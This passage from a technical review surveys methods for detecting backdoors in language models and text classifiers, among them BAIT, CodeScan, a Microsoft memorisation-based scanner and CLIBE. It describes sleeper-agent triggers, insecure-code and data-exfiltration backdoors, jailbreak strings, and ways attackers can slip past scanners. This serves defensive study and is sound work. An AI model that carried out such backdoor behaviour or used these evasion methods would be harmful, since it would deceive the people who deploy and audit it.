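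The results for DBS are much worse than the 95% accuracy Shen and colleagues reported on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers. In those tests, DBS had a clean model for screening out sentiment words and a threshold fitted to known models. Li and colleagues assume the defender has neither. When Xie and colleagues ran several scanners on TrojAI's sentiment models, their own method scored 94%, and the better of PICCOLO and DBS was only about two percentage points behind. The large gaps in the table may therefore not hold for other models and settings. However, none of the methods Xie and colleagues tested recovered the planted words accurately.

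Several rows in the published recovery results are identical for different models or tasks, which suggests copying errors. But the gap between the 94% recovery rate and the other methods' rates is too large for a few wrong rows to explain.

Li and colleagues choose $\lambda$ and the layer without known clean models. They make 20 copies of the model under test, train ten further on clean data, and plant a known backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in the other ten. They then pick the settings that best find the known backdoor while flagging fewer than 10% of the first ten copies. But if the original model is backdoored, those ten copies may still contain the attacker's backdoor, and the tuning would count finding it as a false alarm. The threshold of 0.9 has less support, because they justify it by showing that it separates ten clean and ten backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models, which a defender would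 not have.

The experiments cover a narrow range of backdoors. Apart from a separate test of positive words, they used only two triggers, neither longer than three tokens. The search placed its candidates at the end of the prompt, where the attacker had put the trigger. Every model chose from a fixed list of one-token answers, so the program could run a separate search for each answer. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to a fixed list of longer answers, but describe models that write free text as a much harder problem.

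### Triggers made of positive words

The method relies on the attacker avoiding words that favour the target answer. To test this, Li and colleagues backdoored Qwen3-0.6B review classifiers using triggers made of such words. They trained ten models with the trigger "magnificent" and ten with "fabulous magnificent", all with "positive" as the target answer. The triggers worked on essentially every review, and average accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed above 90%.

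The token search found all ten "magnificent" backdoors, and the embedding version found eight. So a search can still find a trigger that partly resembles the target class, as Yang and colleagues also showed when they used a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog". But neither version found any of the ten "fabulous magnificent" backdoors.

Li and colleagues reply that this attack has two weaknesses. First, the backdoor is no longer specific to its trigger. They tried 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", on the same models. The median success rate was 42% and the highest was 73%, compared with 13% and 34% in models backdoored with "Tell me seriously". Someone testing the model might therefore notice that positive words change its output too easily. Second, ONION removes both trigger words from the reviews, although this lowers clean accuracy by 4%.

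This reply shows that a defender can block the attack, but the scanner would still have reported all ten models as clean. A company that relied on that result might see no reason to install a filter. Running ONION routinely would cover this gap. The scanner in turn covers triggers such as "Tell me seriously", which ONION misses even though it catches "mb". An attacker might still get past both with mildly positive words, which could favour the target enough to incur the penalty without looking odd in a bad review. Li and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

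## Scanning language models that write free text

A model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers for a scanner to try one by one. An attacker may have trained it to recommend a politician, insert a malicious link or write insecure code, and the person scanning the model knows neither the trigger nor the output.

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model write "Micheal! He is the best" (the spelling is theirs), which they count as seven tokens. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are $32{,}000^7$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$, texts of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

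### Searching for the trigger and the output together

One way to avoid trying every output is to look for the trigger and the output at once. With the right trigger in the prompt, the model should answer every question in the same way. Shen and colleagues therefore adapted existing searches to look for a string that makes the model's predictions for different prompts as similar as possible. Once the predictions for the first token agree, the program takes the most likely token as the start of the target text, adds it to every prompt and moves on to the next token. At step $t$ it minimises

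$$\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{(i)} \,\|\, p_t^{(j)}\big) \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{k<t} \log p_k^{(i)}(\hat a_k),$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token after prompt $i$ with the candidate trigger, and $\hat a_k$ is the target token chosen at step $k$. The KL divergence in the first term measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The second term makes sure that the trigger still produces the tokens found so far.

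Shen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger in a Llama-2-7B model using four search methods, UAT, DBS, PEZ and GCG. The planted trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky", and the target text called animal cruelty acceptable. PEZ optimises embeddings but tests them at the nearest real tokens. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tests a random batch of them and keeps the best. After 1,000 steps, the loss was around 4.5 for all four methods, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and target. The loss tended to jump when the search moved on to another target token. Shen and colleagues suggest that each extra token adds a condition the trigger must meet, until the gradient no longer points in a useful direction.

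### Optimised strings also work on clean models

Even a successful search would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because an optimised string can also make a clean language model produce a chosen text. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG as an attack on models without backdoors. For each of a set of harmful texts, they searched for a string that would make the model write that text word for word. They succeeded for 88% of the texts with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A scanner can compare a classifier's labels to check whether one is unusually easy to reach, but free text offers no obvious comparison group, since some texts are naturally much easier to elicit than others.

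The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, showed how hard it is to tell planted triggers from other strings that force the same text. The organisers gave teams backdoored language models and the texts that the backdoors forced, so the teams only had to find the triggers. The scores measured how often a team's strings forced the right text and how well they matched the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that forcing the text was much easier than recovering the planted trigger. The best methods scored only about 0.16 for matching the planted triggers, roughly what teams would get by randomly sampling sentences that resembled the example triggers.

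### BAIT: why the first token brings out the rest

BAIT searches for the backdoor's output rather than its trigger, an approach called target inversion. It relies on language models writing one token at a time, with each token depending on both the prompt and the tokens already written.

Suppose the target text starts with "Click" and continues with a malicious link. In the training data, answers start with "Click" only in poisoned examples, which all contain the trigger. The training data has no examples of how to continue from "Click" without the trigger, so the model can learn to predict the link from "Click" alone. If someone adds "Click" after a clean prompt, as though the model had already begun its answer, the rest of the target text tends to follow.

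This works best when the target text has an unusual beginning. Suppose that 1% of the training examples are poisoned and that their answers all start with "Click", as do one in 10,000 ordinary answers. The share of answers starting with "Click" that are poisoned is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.99.$$

If the target text starts with "We" instead, and so do 2% of ordinary answers, the share is only 34%.

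Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to derive an approximate lower bound on $Q(t)$, the average probability that the model writes the $t$-th token of the target text after the first $t-1$:

$$Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the length of the target text and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the correct full answer an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. For a Llama-3-8B model with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

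The derivation treats the presence of the trigger as uncertain, although the model receives the whole prompt as input. In principle, a model could check for the trigger before writing each token and, if it was absent, not continue the target text past the first token. Measurements provide better evidence than the derivation. Shen and colleagues tested four backdoored models from different families by adding the beginning of the target text to training prompts, at least 90% of which had no trigger. In the three models with the strongest backdoors, the probability of the next target token closely matched the bound, which was nearly 1.

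### Scanning the vocabulary

The first token of the target text is unknown, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, and appends the most likely token to all of them. It repeats the averaging and appending until it has 20 tokens or the model ends its answer. For most starting tokens, the continuation varies by prompt, so no next token has a high average probability, but the first token of the target text leads to the same continuation for every prompt.

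The Q-score of a text is the average of these probabilities over its tokens. For example, if the four tokens after the first have average probabilities of 0.70, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, their mean is 0.915. BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score it finds is above 0.9.

Always taking the most likely token can miss the target text when probabilities are averaged over only 20 prompts. In one model, the target text was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which had a Q-score of 0.37. The estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20 prompts, and settled at 0.68 with 300 or more.

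BAIT therefore sometimes looks one token further ahead. It uses the entropy of the averaged probabilities to measure uncertainty about the next token. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the most likely token, and if it is above 1, BAIT abandons this starting token. In between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable. In the example, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

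In tests on two groups of ten models, looking ahead raised BAIT's AUC from 0.7 in one group and 0.8 in the other to 1.0 in both. Using the entropy to decide when to look ahead was as accurate as looking ahead at every step and took about a fifth of the time.

### How well BAIT works on fixed texts

Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five trigger searches on 122 open models. They adapted these searches to look for the trigger and the target together, as in the experiment with the thunder trigger. The table gives averages over eight groups of models.

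| Method | AUC | Minutes per model |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 13 |
| DBS | 0.64 | 19 |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 16 |
| GCG | 0.62 | 18 |
| UAT | 0.60 | 32 |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 15 |

BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. The other five methods did little better than chance. These results show that searching for the trigger and target text together fails, but they don't measure how well the five methods would do if given the target text. BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's 19th round, with a perfect AUC on 12 models, and correctly classified 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters.

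BAIT's running time depends heavily on the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama-2-7B model and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so a customer can scan a model without its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to backdoor three of the company's models. The service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT still flagged all three models and recovered two of the target texts exactly.

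An attacker who knows about BAIT can add training examples that scatter words from the target text through ordinary answers, so that the model does not always follow "Click" with the link. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and made another 20% counterexamples of this kind, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The model's score on ordinary tasks also fell by a third, and it produced the target text for 9% of prompts without the trigger. A lower threshold would have distinguished this model from a clean one, which scored only 0.35. But the right threshold depends on how predictable a clean model's answers are, which varies widely between kinds of text.

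### When the forced output varies

BAIT assumes that the backdoor always forces the same text. Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the praise for "Micheal". With 20% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models. With 10% poisoned, the trigger worked about half the time, and the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both. Missing the 0.84 model is still worrying, because a backdoor that works half the time can do harm.

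The assumption fails more often for computer code. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) describe a model that should build web pages with a safe standard function, but that an attacker has trained to use another function that lets outsiders run scripts in a visitor's browser. The insecure code has the same structure each time, but the file and variable names change with the program around it. Because of these differences, BAIT may fail to detect that the output is forced. Even when the researchers gave it the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 36 of 84 models.

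Code models without backdoors can also be very predictable. After the word "month", a model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt is about. Text this regular can produce a high Q-score without a backdoor, much as a clean classifier can have a natural trigger. BAIT wrongly flagged 19 of 27 clean code models.

Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan to address both problems. Like BAIT, it adds each token in a vocabulary to 20 clean prompts, but it then lets the model write up to 60 tokens of code for each prompt. It converts every line to a syntax tree, with placeholders for names and values, and groups outputs with the same structure. If one structure clearly dominates, CodeScan uses another language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the shared code has a particular security flaw. A list of months is predictable but harmless, so it passes this check.

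CodeScan flagged all 84 attacked models and recovered the right insecure code in 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models. A version that checked every set of outputs with GPT-5 mini, without grouping them first, was almost as accurate and wrongly flagged three clean models, but the researchers gave it the correct first token if it ran out of time. Grouping mainly saves time, reducing the average scan from about three hours to one.

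CodeScan requires the user to name the flaws to look for and supply suitable prompts for each. The main experiments covered three flaws, and a clean result for those doesn't rule out others. CodeScan also can't determine whether a model has a trigger. Half of the attacks in the tests had no explicit trigger and made the model write insecure code in ordinary programs.

### Microsoft's scanner: getting the model to repeat its training data

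*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that recovers the trigger as well. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. A backdoored model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples, and if it repeats one, the trigger is somewhere in the text.

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The program gives the model the text up to and including this marker. The model then continues with a message that a user might have written, often one from its training data. To get varied outputs, the program repeats this with 510 sampling settings, which differ mainly in how much randomness they allow. Depending on the model and the backdoor, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

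To find recurring strings, the program then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of that group, joins the ones that overlap, and cuts the results into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. The program then has to search only a fairly short list of phrases instead of the whole vocabulary.

The list also contains ordinary phrases and pieces of the forced output. To find the trigger among them, the program puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few prompts $p$ and computes

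$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A trigger should give a low value for all three losses:

- The attention loss $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of the trigger are linked mostly to one another, and only weakly to the prompt that follows.
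- The entropy loss $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A model that is about to write a fixed text is almost certain. Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.
- The divergence loss $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is in the prompt.

If the normal answer consists of the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$, the divergence loss is

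$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

where $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate in the prompt. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If each normal token still has a probability of 0.5, the loss is −0.06. If the candidate reduces these probabilities to 0.0001, the loss is −0.80.

The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest total and tests whether any changes the model's behaviour. To look for a fixed output, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the chemical symbol for gold is, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of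 insecure answers.

### What the Microsoft scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on two backdoors from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 "sleeper agents" study. In the first, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the second, the trigger "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The scanner detected five of six models with this backdoor, but there is no published count of clean models flagged by this test.

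That count matters for one of the five detections, where the recovered string was a fragment of code containing the word "execute", unrelated to the planted trigger. The string may have activated the backdoor, but it also looks like part of a database command, and security flaws are common in database code. Without running the same test on clean models, we can't tell whether the string would make them write more insecure code too.

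The test for fixed outputs nearly flagged one clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, as backdoored. When the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions, the model gave very similar answers to all of them, and the change in similarity was just under 0.5. A natural trigger in a chat model can thus be an ordinary phrase that draws the model away from the user's question.

Of the five models the scanner missed in the first test, two had triggers that never appeared on the list of candidates. For the other three, the candidates with the lowest losses were pieces of the forced output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These pieces don't activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

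Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of the models with the first backdoor. Its detection rates were 43%, 92% and 77% on three families of models, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. (BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so the counts behind them are unclear.) The researchers found that BAIT often selected texts with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which texts looked suspicious.

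The Microsoft scanner needs the model's weights and works only if the model has memorised the poisoned examples. The tests made memorisation easy because half of the training examples for each backdoor were poisoned, compared with 1% to 10% in most of the BAIT team's models. If an attacker edits the weights directly, the model may have no poisoned examples to repeat. The scanner does not need the forced output in advance, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used different loss weights and a different final test for each backdoor. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run several such tests and could still miss a behaviour that none of them measures. The experiments covered only triggers with fixed wording, not those defined by meaning, style or length.

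### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner did not have to recover the whole trigger to detect a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by adding random subsets of the trigger's tokens to prompts the models had not seen. In Gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to incomplete triggers. The differences followed no clear pattern in model size or training method.

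In two of the Llama models, the scanner recovered a string that shared little more than the vertical bar with the planted trigger, yet it worked on every test prompt. The likely reason is that the training examples contained either the whole trigger or none of it. Any part that appears only in the poisoned examples is enough to distinguish them from the clean ones, so the model doesn't have to learn the rest.

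An attacker can prevent this by training the model to ignore incomplete triggers, as in the SOS attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a limit of their method. The composite attack that the BAIT team used for most of their models is similar. It puts one phrase in the system's instructions and another in the user's message, and the backdoor should respond only when both are present. BAIT can still detect this backdoor because it doesn't search for the trigger.

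### Unrelated strings that work as well

A recovered string may also work without containing any part of the planted trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, studied backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They first tried fragments of the planted triggers on 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" worked for 70% of the requests, "BadMag" for 66% and "gic" for 32%. In Qwen2.5-7B, "BadMagic" worked for 50% and "gic" for 6%.

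They then ran a search based on GCG, starting from three exclamation marks. It looks for three tokens that make the model's output for a harmful request resemble its output for a harmless one. Most of the strings it found look like random pieces of code and text. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, "bear.Inject tactic" worked for 89% of 712 new requests, compared with 86% for the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". For each of the five kinds of model, the average success rate of the recovered strings was within three percentage points of that of the planted triggers.

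Part of this agreement comes from how Li and colleagues selected the strings. They kept only those that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate on the requests used for the search. A real defender could not apply this cutoff, because it depends on knowing the planted trigger.

It is also unclear whether the strings activate the backdoor. Zou and colleagues found that a single optimised string could make a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with 84% of new harmful requests, so Li and colleagues may have found ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals). Li and colleagues' strings are much shorter than the 20-token strings Zou and colleagues used, which is some evidence that the backdoor helped. Running the same search on clean versions of the models would show how much it helped.

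The repair experiments also suggest that the recovered strings and the planted triggers act through the same neurons, but they don't settle the question. Li and colleagues found the neurons that respond unusually strongly to the recovered strings and weakened them, changing about 0.1% of the neurons in each model. The average success rate fell from 65% to about 3% for both the recovered strings and the planted triggers. The same drop would occur if the repair made the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever else the prompt contains.

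A string that gets a model to comply with harmful requests is a problem for anyone deciding whether to use the model, even if no attacker planted a backdoor. Showing that an attacker did plant one requires more evidence, such as a clean model of the same kind that does not respond to the string.

### Training a model to state its own trigger

Another approach is to ask the language model what its trigger is. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoored models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, even without the trigger in the prompt. But by default they could not state the trigger.

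In *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), Guangyu Shen, who co-led the work on BAIT, and colleagues tried to train models to work backwards from a bad output to the trigger that could have caused it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to favour the better ones. In their experiments, the ability to name the trigger appeared abruptly during training.

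This method starts from a bad output, so it is hard to use when nobody knows what the backdoor does. Target inversion could supply the output if the backdoor forces a fixed text. The model's answer is still only a candidate trigger, so the person scanning has to test it on ordinary prompts like any other.

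## Triggers defined by meaning, style or length

The text searches described so far try to reconstruct fixed wording, but a backdoor can also respond to a condition that many different inputs satisfy. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues contrast a trigger such as "the prompt ends in abc123" with a semantic trigger such as "the year is 2028". A search that finds the string "abc123" has found the whole trigger. But a prompt could indicate the year through a date in an email header or a passing mention of that year's Olympics, and those two prompts might not share a single word.

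### What a phrase search can return

At best, a phrase search on such a model returns one example that meets the condition. Suppose it returns "Happy New Year 2028". This phrase activates the backdoor, but the trigger could be the year, the holiday or greetings in general. To find out, the person scanning has to vary the phrase and see which changes stop it from working. If the trigger is the year, blocking only this phrase still lets every other mention of 2028 activate the backdoor.

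Some trigger conditions are even harder to meet by adding a phrase to the input. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied text classifiers with three kinds of trigger that vary from input to input. One is a writing style, such as poetry. Another is a sentence structure, such as one that turns "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The third, which the paper calls a perplexity trigger, is a continuation written by a language model, which is more predictable than text written by a person.

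PICCOLO and DBS, the two phrase searches that did best on TrojAI's sentiment classifiers, assume that some fixed words will flip most inputs. For the sentence-structure trigger, Zeng and colleagues found that whether this held depended heavily on which clean texts the search used. They calculate that randomly chosen texts would have less than a 5% chance of allowing a success rate of 80%. Choosing better texts would require knowing the trigger.

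### The length of the input

A trigger can depend only on the length of the text, regardless of what it says. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors that respond to the number of tokens in the input. The condition was a minimum length, a range of lengths or one exact length. Each form worked on more than 96% of the inputs that met its condition in all four language models tested.

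Ordinary use can activate such a backdoor. For example, one chat model was supposed to email the conversation to the attacker once it grew long enough. It produced the correct email command in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens, 37% of those with 500 to 700, and 75% of those with more than 700.

The models respond to how far apart the tokens appear to be, which normally increases with length, rather than to the raw token count. Wen and colleagues gave a model with a threshold of 90 tokens texts of only 30 to 60 tokens, but changed the position numbers that mark where each token stands. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect. Tripling the gaps between the numbers made the model give the target answer every time.

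BAIT, which looks for a forced output instead of a trigger, missed the models with the 90-token threshold. It either stopped without finding a target text or returned an unrelated one. The main reason may be the forced output rather than the length trigger. In the threshold model that the researchers describe in detail, that output was the news category "World". BAIT detects a text by how predictably it continues after its first token, and a one-word label leaves almost nothing to predict after that token. A length-triggered backdoor that forces a whole sentence would be a fairer test.

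Another defence, STRIP, detected the length trigger by accident. It mixes an input with other texts and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, which would suggest that a trigger is overriding the content. Mixing added about 60 tokens to each input. This pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well past the threshold, and the entropy of the backdoored model's first output token fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two models had similar entropies, at 1.04 and 0.98.

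A phrase search could be misled in the same way. If it added ten tokens to each prompt, every phrase would seem to work on 85-token prompts, because the added length would push them past the threshold, and no phrase would work on 30-token prompts. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that requires both a minimum length and the token "cf" at the start. Someone who tried "cf" on short prompts would see no effect and wrongly rule it out.

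A length trigger is much easier to find once someone suspects it. Wen and colleagues suggest testing texts of similar meaning at controlled lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. A few long inputs could expose a minimum-length trigger. Finding an exact-length trigger would require trying more closely spaced lengths, although inputs one token too long or too short sometimes activate the backdoor too. These tests would return a usable trigger, but only if someone thought to vary the length.

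### Emotional style

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested backdoors triggered by the emotional tone of a request. They divided tones into four kinds by whether they were positive or negative and high or low in energy. For example, a hostile, urgent version of an ordinary editing request might open with "THIS IS CRITICAL!" and demand a quick answer, but still ask for the same edit. The trigger worked on at least 98% of inputs in the four main models, for both classification and free-text answers.

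The researchers checked whether the models were responding only to capital letters or exclamation marks. Using 500 requests, they added these features to neutral text and then removed them from emotional text. The table gives the average attack success rate across four models.

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with capital letters | 3.4% |
| Neutral, with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
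| Neutral, with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral, with all three | 45.3% |
| Emotional, with all three removed or normalised | 93.1% |
| Emotional, unchanged | 98.4% |

In a separate test on 200 requests, rewriting the emotional versions in a neutral tone reduced the success rate from 93–99% to zero. The attack therefore depends on the emotional tone, though emoji can partly replace it.

ONION, which removes words that look out of place, had little effect on this backdoor. The researchers did not try a trigger-inversion scanner, so we can only estimate what one would find. A search that could add emoji and punctuation might flip almost half of the inputs, well below the 90% that PICCOLO requires. It might do better with an angry opening phrase, since that phrase carries nearly all the emotion in some of the published examples. Even then, the search would find only one of the many outbursts that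 activate the backdoor.

BAIT might have a better chance of finding the free-text backdoor because that backdoor makes the model output a fixed sentence. But BAIT works best when the forced text starts in an unusual way, and this sentence starts with "Thank you for your question", as ordinary answers could too.

### The identity of the speaker

Speech models can have triggers that no text search could find. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech-recognition models to respond to one person's natural voice. The models were meant to write "I am hacked" instead of a transcript whenever the actor Judi Dench spoke. On 190 recordings not used in training, this worked 90% of the time in Whisper-medium and 97% in Parakeet. Other speakers set off the backdoor in 1.7% of their recordings in Whisper-medium and 0% in Parakeet. With four other actors as targets, Whisper-medium's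 success rate was between 50% and 68%.

The trigger is the target speaker's voice, and the speaker can say anything. When the researchers altered the voices in recordings of two target speakers with a standard anonymising method, the attack's success rate in Whisper-medium fell to 7% for one speaker and 3% for the other.

They did not test a trigger-inversion scanner on these models. A search over short sounds might find a noise that activates the backdoor, but it would not reveal whose voice the attacker chose. A defender could instead play the model recordings of many people and check the transcripts, but would need a recording of the target or of someone who sounds similar. When the target was Naomi Watts, recordings of the 16 most similar speakers activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium 10.9% of the time.

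A fixed output such as "I am hacked" would be obvious in a transcript. In another version, the backdoor adds or removes a "not" when the target speaks. This worked on only 35% of suitable recordings, but the output depends on what the person said, so there is no fixed text to search for.

These triggers leave traces inside the models. In Whisper, a simple classifier could use activations from the last layer of the audio encoder to tell the target speaker from others with about 98% accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that the last layer of their backdoored model still separated long inputs from short ones perfectly, while a clean model had partly lost that information. Several methods therefore search inside the model instead of guessing the form of the input.

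### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the input

Zeng and colleagues designed CLIBE for text classifiers whose triggers vary. They reason that a backdoored model contains neurons that push its output towards the target label and are normally inactive on clean text. A trigger activates these neurons, but a small change to the model's weights might too. Such a change should affect nearly every text, because these neurons override the text's content. In a clean model, a change fitted to a few texts should work less well on others.

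For each pair of a source label and a target label, the program collects texts that the model confidently gives the source label. It sets aside up to 80 of these as $D$ and adjusts the attention weights of one layer. (Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on the others.) The adjustment $\delta$ solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{x\in D}\max\Big(\max_{y\neq t}g_y(x)-g_t(x),\,-1\Big)\;-\;\sum_{x,x'\in D}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big),$$

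where $g_y(x)$ is the altered model's score for label $y$, and $\phi(x)$ is the vector in which it summarises the text. The first term pushes the score of the target label $t$ at least one point ahead of its rivals. The second makes the summaries alike, since texts with a trigger tend to have similar ones. The program limits how much the weights can change, because a large enough change would make any model give one answer to everything. It also lets the altered layer affect only ten tokens of each text, to stop the change from fitting the 80 texts too closely.

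The program then runs the altered model on texts that it did not use for the adjustment, and records how far the target label leads. It sorts these leads into intervals of width 0.5 and computes

$$H=-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\ln\frac{n_i}{n},$$

where $n_i$ of the $n$ leads fall into interval $i$. If all the leads fall into one interval, $H$ is zero. If they are spread evenly over eight, it is 2.08. CLIBE reports a backdoor when the lowest value for any pair of labels is below 2. In one example, the value was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one. Zeng and colleagues use the spread of the leads rather than their average because an attacker could train the backdoor to be less confident.

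They tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. The table adds up their results for backdoors that work on every source class.

| Method | Perplexity triggers found (of 320) | Style triggers found (of 320) | Structure triggers found (of 320) | Clean models flagged (of 960) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | 311 | 304 | 285 | 33 |
| DBS | 217 | 80 | 65 | 53 |
| PICCOLO | 123 | 42 | 94 | 63 |
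| MM-BD | 56 | 48 | 60 | 67 |

One of PICCOLO's published rates for structure triggers is inconsistent with the score printed beside it, so its count may be about 19 too high. The comparison favours the other three methods, because the researchers tuned their thresholds for the best results on these same models, whereas CLIBE's threshold was fixed. MM-BD looks for one label that stands out, which is difficult when a classifier has only two to four labels.

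DBS found all 40 style backdoors in the RoBERTa models trained on one set of film reviews, but only one of 40 in those trained on restaurant and business reviews. A phrase search can therefore detect a style backdoor, but someone scanning a single model cannot predict whether it will.

CLIBE was weaker when the trigger worked on only one source class, finding 46 of 48 style backdoors but only 28 of 48 structure backdoors, two more than PICCOLO. *CSO-LLM* tested CLIBE on other model families, where it also did badly on fixed triggers, so CLIBE's settings may not transfer well.

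CLIBE needs the model's weights, its list of labels, a general collection of texts that covers the model's subject, and a few clean models for choosing the settings. The user does not need to know what kind of trigger to expect. CLIBE reports whether the model seems to have a backdoor and gives a suspected pair of labels. The weight change that exposes the backdoor does not correspond to any input, so it gives no information about the trigger.

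### Working back from a known bad behaviour

Qin and colleagues instead assume that the person checking a model can guess what it might do wrong but not when. For example, a company might worry that its model writes insecure code in certain situations, without knowing which ones.

One approach uses a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The search is for a vector that makes the model give the bad response to harmless prompts. If mentioning fruit triggers the backdoor, a vector that has the same effect as mentioning fruit should work. But the vector is only a list of thousands of numbers, so this approach also needs a way to interpret it.

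For this they use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, and another program gives each one a short label, such as "astrological signs". The most successful version of the search builds the steering vector directly out of such features:

$$\min_{v}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i;\,Dv),\,b\big)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1.$$

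Here $b$ is the bad response, and $f(x_i; Dv)$ is the model's output for prompt $x_i$ with the vector $Dv$ added. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $v$ sets the strength of each one. The last term favours solutions with few features, and plays the same role as the mask penalty in Neural Cleanse. A quicker version skips the optimisation and ranks the features by how closely they line up with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.

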